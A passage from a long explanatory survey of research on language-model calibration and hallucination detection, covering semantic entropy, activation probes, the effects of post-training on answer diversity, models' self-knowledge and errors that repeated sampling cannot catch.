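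A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models is easier to interpret. The first is the base model Mistral 7B, and the second is the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example conversations. The third then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two candidate responses. The base and supervised models were much better calibrated than the DPO model. We would expect this from the theory, because its first step depends on the next-token loss, which DPO and reinforcement learning replace with other objectives. The theory doesn't imply that these methods must make a model poorly calibrated, and some of the post-trained models in the study were reasonably calibrated. Those that weren't were usually overconfident.

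Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared Pythia 7B with Dolly 7B, the same model fine-tuned on instruction-following examples. Calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.36, and average entropy over four fixed answer options fell from 1.32 to 0.92 nats, where random guessing gives 1.39. This may be because the fine-tuning examples were quite unlike the causal reasoning questions in the test, since a model can be calibrated on one kind of text and not on another.

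### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought reasoning disrupted calibration even in base models, usually by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the third step of their argument. Before working through a problem, a model generally can't predict what answer it will reach, so it can't adjust its first tokens accordingly.

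Disagreement among reasoned answers can therefore lead a detector to exaggerate the doubt about the majority answer, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk for a user who takes a single answer. If 60% of the samples are right, four in ten such users will get a wrong answer.

The team also tested the third step directly. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to give the model's final answer to a GSM8K problem immediately. They trained each adapter to match the distribution of the model's own 50 answers, whether right or wrong. The better an adapter matched that distribution on held-out problems, the better calibrated the original model tended to be. The poor matches were the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model answering in sentences. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation across 15 combinations of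 model and answer style on one dataset.

### Why ranking can survive when calibration does not

Most people use post-trained models. The detectors in the last section worked on many of them, which was possible because a detector needs only the order of the scores.

Suppose a model splits its probability between two answers to each question, and post-training cubes those probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. An 80/20 split becomes 98/2, and a 60/40 split becomes 77/23. If the top answers are still right 80% and 60% of the time, the model is now overconfident on both kinds of question. But the top answer's probability is still higher on the first kind, so a detector with access to the exact probabilities would rank the questions in the same order as before.

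Sharpening hurts real detectors because they use only a few samples. With the 80/20 split, ten samples all give the top answer 11% of the time before sharpening and 86% of the time after. For the 60/40 split, the figure rises from under 1% to 7%. Many more questions therefore tie at an entropy of zero, including some on which the unanimous answer is wrong.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured both properties on three post-trained models, averaging over four sets of questions. The Qwen model had a poor calibration error of 0.259 but an AUROC of 0.788, which is about as high as semantic entropy usually reaches. The figures were 0.173 and 0.747 for Llama, and 0.201 and 0.743 for Mistral. Part of the calibration error probably comes from using $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$ to convert entropy into a confidence score. This formula gives the five-three-two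 split a confidence of 0.36, although the top answer has half the samples.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on Llama 2 7B and its post-trained chat version, using five sets of short questions. The average AUROC was 0.815 for the base model and 0.789 for the chat model. AUROC was lower for the chat model on four of the five sets, with the largest drop on real Google searches (from 0.775 to 0.724), and very slightly higher on trivia. Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, so the individual differences are weak evidence, but the overall result is a small loss. Both models are from 2023, and the chat model's post-training was much lighter than what developers do now.

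### How far post-training narrows the answers

Heavier reinforcement learning is more concerning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment on two small Qwen2.5 models before and after training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Across 256 responses to each problem, training reduced the entropy of the final answers at every level of difficulty. This included problems that the original model almost never solved, so the trained model had often settled on a wrong answer to those.

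A reward for correctness alone does nothing to prevent this. Yu and colleagues explain that every wrong response earns zero, whether or not it matches the other wrong responses. The next-token loss, by contrast, penalizes a confident mistake more than a less confident one.

Even so, this kind of training doesn't necessarily ruin detection. When Yu and colleagues further trained three post-trained models with a correctness-only reward, using 10,000 questions that require combining several facts, the average AUROC changed by 0.02 or less. Much of the narrowing may have already happened during the earlier post-training, though.

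In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions to find the point in training at which a model's answers narrow. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. Other models showed far less narrowing. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 model and 1% for Mistral 7B after post-training. In one series of related models, it rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. In another, which used a different DPO recipe followed by reinforcement learning, it reached only 0.5%.

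The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu grouped answers by the letter pairs they share, which measures wording as much as meaning. The base Qwen model averaged more than nine groups for ten answers, and much of that variety was probably in the phrasing. When entailment models grouped the answers instead, the share of questions on which all of post-trained Qwen's answers fell into one group dropped from 28.5% to between 6% and 9%. Grouping by a looser measure of similarity raised that share. TruthfulQA is also the dataset on which Nakkiran and colleagues expected their theory to fail.

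The difference between models is the best-supported finding. In OpenHalDet, the benchmark in the last section, methods that compare samples did worse on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.1. Post-training may have narrowed the range of Qwen3's answers unusually strongly, which would explain the difference.

Raising the temperature seems to recover only part of the variety. In a smaller test on 50 questions, with five samples each, Liu found that all five answers fell into a single group on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and still did on 38% at 1.5.

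Answers can become less varied without becoming less informative. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that a given increase in uncertainty about individual tokens came with nearly three times as much added variety of meaning in fine-tuned models as in base models. A base model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", a difference that doesn't help detect confabulations. If post-training mostly removes this kind of uncertainty, the disagreement that remains could be more informative. This may partly explain why the chat version of Llama 2 lost so little.

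### Training a model to disagree with itself

If post-training can narrow the range of answers, further training might widen it again. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) first found that, on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers, so no method of comparing the samples could have flagged those errors.

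One treatment was supervised fine-tuning that paired each question with several wordings of the correct answer. The other used DPO to make the model prefer a list of varied wordings over a repetitive one. The table gives AUROC for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 (58.8%) | 0.778 (69.3%) |
| Ordinary supervised | 0.803 (48.0%) | 0.775 (55.5%) |
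| Varied wordings, supervised | 0.805 (51.8%) | 0.807 (60.8%) |
| Varied wordings, DPO | 0.807 (58.8%) | 0.816 (69.5%) |
| Both treatments | 0.839 (52.8%) | 0.810 (61.0%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers achieved two thirds of Qwen's headline AUROC gain, from 0.732 to 0.839. Every version that included supervised fine-tuning also made both models less accurate, and their new mistakes may be easier to catch. The DPO results are more convincing because the AUROC rose while accuracy stayed the same. DPO's effects on the other two datasets were mixed, and Mistral's AUROC fell slightly on the Wikipedia questions.

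It is odd that this works, because the training examples varied only in wording, which semantic entropy ignores. Yet disagreement in meaning increased, and more so for wrong answers than for right ones. Perhaps a model that is less tied to one phrasing also becomes more likely to give other answers, and it has more of them to give when it has not learned the fact. Li, Dai and Li also report that the entropy of a fine-tuned model's answers helps to predict the original model's errors, which suggests that the original model was uncertain about at least some of the wrong answers it repeated, even though its samples didn't show it.

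Yu and colleagues used a more direct method. They drew eight answers to each training question and added a second reward alongside the one for correctness. This reward was higher when a right answer agreed with the other seven or a wrong answer disagreed with them. The average AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.868 for Qwen, from 0.747 to 0.834 for Llama and from 0.743 to 0.805 for Mistral, and calibration errors fell by a third or more. The improvement also held on question sets that were not used in training.

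The second reward can't replace the first, because when a model is mostly wrong, the easiest way to earn the second reward is to give eight different wrong answers. The researchers therefore started with a low weight on it and raised that weight during training. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its starting level, although on the training dataset Llama reached 27.0%, compared with 30.8% under the correctness reward alone.

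Disagreement starts as a by-product of learning to predict text, but a developer who trains a model this way deliberately makes it a signal of error as well.

### Anticipating an answer and knowing that it is right

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues requires only that a model can predict its own answers, without having to identify the correct one. If a model would name 3 July as a person's birthday in half its runs, it must be able to predict that proportion, whether or not the person was born on that date. Nakkiran and colleagues can therefore test this condition with an adapter that is never given a correct answer.

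The shares match the accuracy because training has fitted them to the truth over many similar questions. This match holds across the group, not for each question. Out of 100 questions on which a calibrated model's top answer has a 90% share, the top answer will be wrong on about ten, and its share is the same on those ten as on the other ninety.

This limits detection even when calibration is perfect. If the top answer's share were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions, and always matched accuracy exactly, ranking the top answers by share would give an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The limit depends on the spread, which won't be so even for real questions. But a detector that scores 0.8 may already be using most of the information in the share, and a better way of comparing samples would then add little.

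The theory also gives a reason to look for the signal inside a single run. If a model has to shape its first token according to the answers it is likely to reach, some estimate of their spread should be easily accessible before it writes anything. The adapter experiment is consistent with that, but it involved extra training on 50 samples per question. It shows that a model can readily learn to predict the spread of its own answers, but not that the prediction was present before that training.

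## Whether the signal is present inside a single run

An observer can compute semantic entropy by comparing all ten answers, but the model generates each one without access to the other nine. A sceptic can therefore accept that disagreement predicts error and still deny that the model had the information it needed to abstain during any single run.

Whether the sceptic is right depends on what it means for the signal to be available. There are three possibilities:

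- **Computable:** an observer can work it out by running the model many times.
- **Decodable:** a probe can read it from the activations of one run.
- **Usable:** the model's own computation can draw on it when choosing a response, including whether to abstain.

The detectors' success shows that the signal can be computed, but the claim that models can detect their own confabulations is true only if the models can use it. A usable signal must be present in the activations, but it could be there without affecting what the model writes.

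For short answers, a single run can contain the signal, which weakens the sceptic's point. If a model hasn't learned a date, its token probabilities are already spread out where the date belongs in the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) measured how well the token-level entropy of a single answer predicts errors on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Llama 3.3 70B, slightly better than semantic entropy (0.91 and 0.81).

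Just before the model gives the date, it may already have written "Kalai was born on", and almost anything that fits the sentence is a date. The signal would be more useful for abstaining if it were present before the answer began, but at that stage the next-token probabilities may show only whether the answer will start with "Kalai" or "The".

### Predicting semantic entropy from one run

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether the activations of one run reveal how much the answers would vary over many. They built the probe as follows:

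1. Ask the model a question, take its most likely answer, and save the activations at every layer.
2. Draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low". The cut-off is the one that keeps the entropies within each group as close as possible to the group's average, measured by squared differences.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the saved activations.

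The classifier is a logistic regression,

$$\hat p(\text{high}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself does not change, unlike in the adapter experiment of Nakkiran and colleagues. Nor do the labels require anyone to know the correct answers, because they describe only the model's own behaviour. The recipe also works for other kinds of output if there is a way to group them. For program code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups solutions by how they behave rather than by entailment.

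Kossen and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the answer and the last token of the question. At the end of a short answer, the probes separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Later layers generally worked best for short answers, but the best layer for full-sentence answers was more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mostly deal with the wording of the next token.

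Some of the highest figures need discounting because one of the four datasets has many yes-no questions. Their answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can do well on this dataset just by recognising a yes-no question, and for Llama 2 7B the AUROC was very high even in early layers.

A further test makes it harder to explain all the results by saying that the probe only learned which trivia topics are hard. The team gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions together with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had never seen a question with a passage in training. Adding a passage doesn't change a question's topic, so a probe that had only learned which topics are hard should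 have given about the same estimate.

These probes can also flag errors. On familiar datasets they did about as well as probes trained on whether answers were right, with average AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. On datasets that neither kind of probe had seen, the entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11. They did not do as well as semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Kossen and colleagues found that entropy was easier to predict from activations than correctness was. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends partly on the world outside it.

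This is good evidence that the signal can be decoded from a single run, at least for short answers from open models of 2023 and 2024. It also answers part of the sceptic's objection, since one run contains an estimate of what the other nine would look like. But although a probe needs only one run, it still reads the signal from outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model itself detects the signal.

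### Asking the model

A more direct approach is to ask the model for the information and check whether it appears in the output. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports two versions of this test, on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The first measure is P(True), the self-assessment method that Farquhar and colleagues later compared with semantic entropy. The model receives the question again with its own proposed answer, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True" rather than "False". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration considerably.

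P(True) also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt included five sampled answers to the same question, labelled as brainstormed ideas. This prompt gives the model the same evidence that an outside observer gets by sampling repeatedly. The result shows that a model can use disagreement among answers in its prompt, but a model that answers only once has no other answers to compare.

The other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates before proposing one. The researchers added an output for this estimate and trained the whole model using labels from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from the others.

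| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but much did not. The paper also points out that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general, rather than which ones it can answer. The researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

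Newer models are not reliably better at this without training. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and OLMo2 models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They compared each decision with the results of five attempts at the problem. For mathematics, a problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. They scored the decisions by macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and how well it identifies those it can't. A model that can solve 80% of the problems and attempts all of them scores 0.44.

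The four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 in mathematics, so their decisions were little better than always going ahead. The OLMo2 models scored 0.67 and 0.74. For the two smallest Qwen3 models, a probe of the activations for the question scored 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.53 and 0.51 for the models' own decisions.

That gap looks like direct evidence that a model has information it doesn't use, but some of it may only reflect the threshold for choosing "solve" over "pass". The probe learned its threshold from labelled examples, and the prompted model did not. Macro F1, unlike AUROC, penalises a model that ranks problems well but is too willing to try them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised the two models' scores to 0.84 and 0.85 without making them worse at solving problems. The models made these decisions after writing a short rationale but before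 attempting the problem, so a model can, at least with training, act on this kind of information without a second answer to compare.

### Longer answers and chains of agents

Reading uncertainty from a single run is most useful for long answers, where sampling works worst. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers, token by token as the model writes. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each item as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The table gives some of the AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for probes trained together with LoRA adapters, a method that alters the model as well as reading from it.

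| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data contained no medical or mathematical answers, so they had not simply learned the subject matter. But they were trained on labels of whether answers were true, so they may use a different signal from the one that makes sampled answers disagree.

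Much of what probes detect may not be specific to the run that produced the text. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read answers written by the others, with a probe attached to the reading model. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe was used on its own model's answers, and larger reading models did better. The reading model has no access to the writing model's uncertainty, so a probe that works almost as well there must rely mainly on how the text compares with what the reading model has learned. That information may still be useful for deciding when to abstain, but it is not a trace of the other answers the writing model could have given.

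The team also built a system that replaced an answer with an abstention as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA this made the remaining answers more accurate, but cutting false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. As in the systems that compare samples, the abstention came from a surrounding program.

A related problem arises in agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions, such as web searches, and often passes results from one component to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a search query looks the same whether the model strongly preferred it or nearly chose another, so the next component receives no sign of the model's uncertainty. In a small Qwen model, probes could recover labels based on semantic entropy, and did so better in deeper layers. Across the models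 the team tested, later components were less overconfident when they also received a signal of the earlier uncertainty.

Less information about a model's uncertainty is lost within a single answer than when one agent passes only text to another. A language model computes each new token from the activations at all earlier positions as well as from the text, so a sign of uncertainty in the activations at the end of the question remains available for the rest of the answer. A second agent that receives only the text has no access to those activations.

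### Answers that a reader can decode and the model doesn't give

The correct answer itself sometimes seems to be present in a run that ends in a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each, about facts such as where a person was born. They examined the models just before the answer, on questions where the model preferred a wrong first token to the right one. They call the right token readable if, somewhere in the middle layers, it scores higher than a set of up to eight decoys, correct answers to other questions of the same kind.

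How often this happens depends on the method used to read the activations. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer, turning them into token scores. It made the right token readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. A version that corrects the lens for known distortions gave 33% to 43%, and a trained probe gave 27% to 31%. The same probe trained on randomly assigned answers gave 10% to 15%, roughly the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys.

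The effect is real, but the three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of them. Ruscio and Thompson warn that their measure "should not be interpreted as a belief state".

They also tried to repair the failures by pushing the final activations towards the right token until its support matched the typical level in the model's successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of cases, while a random push of the same size almost never did. But the full answer was then correct only 31% to 38% of the time, and readable failures were no easier to repair than the rest.

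Both the reading and the repair depend on someone who already has the correct answer, so they don't show that the model knows the answer and fails to say it. The reader only checks whether a given token ranks above a few decoys, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary without being told which token is right. To abstain, the model would need a sign that the answer it is about to give is unreliable, and the study did not look for one.

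In another of its experiments, which bears more closely on confabulation, each model answered 18 to 45 questions correctly with one prompt layout and wrongly with another. Copying activations from the successful run into the later layers of the failing one made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%. For these questions, an irrelevant detail of the prompt determined whether the fact reached the output, and the difference was already present in the activations before the last quarter of the model's layers.

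### What a probe adds

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information for a classifier to learn the label from examples. The model itself may never combine those activations the way the classifier does.

The probe may also have learned a less interesting property than the one it was trained to predict. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated a well-known experiment in which a classifier, SAPLMA, used a model's activations to judge whether statements were true. They got nearly the same results, with an average accuracy of 83% for Llama 2 7B. But many of the false statements came from filling a template at random, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The classifier generalised much less well to more realistic test sets, which they built from text that the models themselves generated.

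Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave Llama 2 models questions followed by either a right or a wrong answer, and found that right answers changed the final activations more than wrong ones did. They took this as a sign of "awareness". But the models had written neither answer, so the result is about how they process other people's text.

To find out what probes learn, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained them to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's activations as it read the question, and others used the activations of a different model reading the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the best alternative.

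This could be because models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. The team therefore looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual ones, a model's own activations did better than the other model's by about 5%, in all nine comparisons. In mathematics they had no advantage. The size of the factual gap is hard to interpret, because on these questions any signal specific to the other model points to the wrong result. But the gap would be hard to explain if activations held only general information about the question.

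Other tests of whether a model has special access to itself have given mixed results:

- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted their own correctness rather than another model's.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their responses, and each was equally good at predicting the other's.
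- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answers.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model introspects only if it can judge itself more accurately than another model with the same outside information can. That standard is sensible for introspection, but a model can have good reason to abstain without meeting it. Any model could recognise, for example, that a question asks for an obscure person's birthday and that models usually get such questions wrong. Special access matters mainly for questions on which models differ, where the evidence points to a small advantage on facts.

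### A feature that affects whether the model answers

Better evidence comes from changing an activation and seeing whether the response changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler components called features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one feature that was active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and another that was active on names it couldn't. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. The same features distinguished known from unknown names of basketball players, films, songs and cities.

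These features also affect refusals. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model made the model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the feature sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so they may exaggerate the features' usual influence.

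Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and traced more of its parts. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers switch them off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it says it can't find a record of such a person. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random.

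The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

The mechanism also suggests how a confident false answer can arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-name features were active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the known-name features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked about a less familiar researcher.

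In this case the policy did respond to something inside the model, but that was familiarity with the name. Familiarity is only a rough guide to how much a model's answers would vary. The known-name features may be active for a person whose birthday the model hasn't learned, and semantic entropy would then be high for a question about that birthday.

### What would show that the signal is usable

Kossen and colleagues changed the questions and observed the probe's output, but did not change the activations it reads. A causal test would keep the question fixed, strengthen or weaken the direction the probe uses while keeping activations within their normal range, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. It should include questions about familiar people whose details the model hasn't learned, to distinguish an effect of entropy from one of familiarity.

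If the model then abstained more as the signal rose, its policy would already depend on the signal to some extent. Models can sometimes report changes of this general kind. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations, and in some settings the model detected the insertion and named the concept correctly.

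If abstention did not change, the signal might be a by-product that the rest of the model can't use, or one that the policy could use but doesn't. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train the model to abstain, then remove the direction that the probe had found before training. If the new abstentions disappeared while the model's other abilities survived, the training would have connected the policy to a signal that was already there. If the abstentions persisted, the model would probably have learned to rely on something else.

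Evidence of this kind already exists for name recognition. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been taught to decline questions, and the chat model's refusals depended on those features. Post-training apparently used a distinction already present in the base model. A comparable result for the spread of a model's answers would largely answer the sceptic's objection.

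## Errors that repeated sampling does not reveal

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten sampled answers agree, so the detector can't distinguish a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way from one that it always gets right. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from one run has the same weakness, because its training labels mark both questions as "low".

In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release for the 2024 paper, Farquhar warned, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures of AI occur when a system does something bad but is confident and systematic.

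Some errors of this kind are likely because a model trained to predict text will tend to repeat a misconception that appears often in its training text.

### The same wrong answer every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detectors do on consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a consistent error if an entailment model judged all 16 answers to mean the same thing. The table gives the range of AUROC values over four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

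| Detector | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect these errors almost by definition, since they were selected for agreement across samples. It can do worse than guessing, because some right answers vary a little between samples and so get higher scores than the errors. If every consistent error scores zero and 73% of right answers do too, counting ties as half gives an AUROC of $0.73/2$, or about 0.36.

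Probes on a model's activations also do worse on consistent errors, but they stay well above chance, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the samples don't. That information may not be about the model's own uncertainty, though. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B's activations detected its consistent errors in science with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which only read Qwen's answers, scored 0.81, and one on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors.

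Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The measured size of that share depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model splits its probability 80/20 between two one-token answers, all 15 samples will give the more likely answer 4% of the time at temperature 1 and 40% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors counted as consistent would therefore have shown disagreement at the temperature Farquhar and colleagues used.

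### Strong but false associations

A model can also be confidently wrong about something that few people get wrong, because it has learned a strong association and applies it to the wrong question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of such errors. Its example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. Asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may answer "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The same association gives the right answer to other questions about him, such as where he taught law. (The paper's own example, that he studied in Chicago, is false.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland without having learned any association between her and the city.

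To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the words that name the person. When a language model predicts the next token, its attention layers draw on earlier tokens, so blocking attention to the name makes the model finish the sentence without information about who it concerns. If the token probabilities barely change, the original answer depended little on the person.

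The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before blocking, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

The sums run over all possible next tokens $v$. The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing and $\ln 2$ if the two distributions have no tokens in common. A wrong answer is "associated" if its divergence is above the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

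The base model Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and got 3,506 right. Of its errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. For Mistral 7B, 14% of errors were associated. The cut-off for an associated error is the average for right answers. This is strict, because many right answers must themselves fall below it, and a lower cut-off would have classed more errors as associated.

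The next table shows how well various signals separated each kind of error from right answers on Llama 3 8B, again as AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
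| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Sampling detects associated errors poorly, but better than chance, so at least some of them vary between runs. Associated errors and consistent errors overlap, but they are not the same category.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and right answers arises because the labelling selects errors that depend on the subject as heavily as right answers do. But they also disturbed the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, which they had not used for labelling, and right answers and associated errors again responded alike.

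They then tried to train the models to refuse. One version of Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

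The proposed explanation is that unassociated errors look alike inside the model. When the model has little information about the person, its activations before the answer mostly reflect the wording of the template, so a model can learn one pattern for all of these errors. The activations for associated errors differ from subject to subject, as they do for right answers.

This result is encouraging for the fourth link, that a policy could act on the signal, at least for unassociated errors. A model that gives a single answer learned to decline to answer in most of these cases, but it also lost nearly three in ten right answers.

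Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. The team sorted subjects into three groups by popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up about 29% of the errors in that group.

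### Certain in one wording, right in another

Some errors are consistent only for a particular wording of the question. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They put a harmless introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly. They measured the model's certainty using the probability of its first answer token, the gap between its two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

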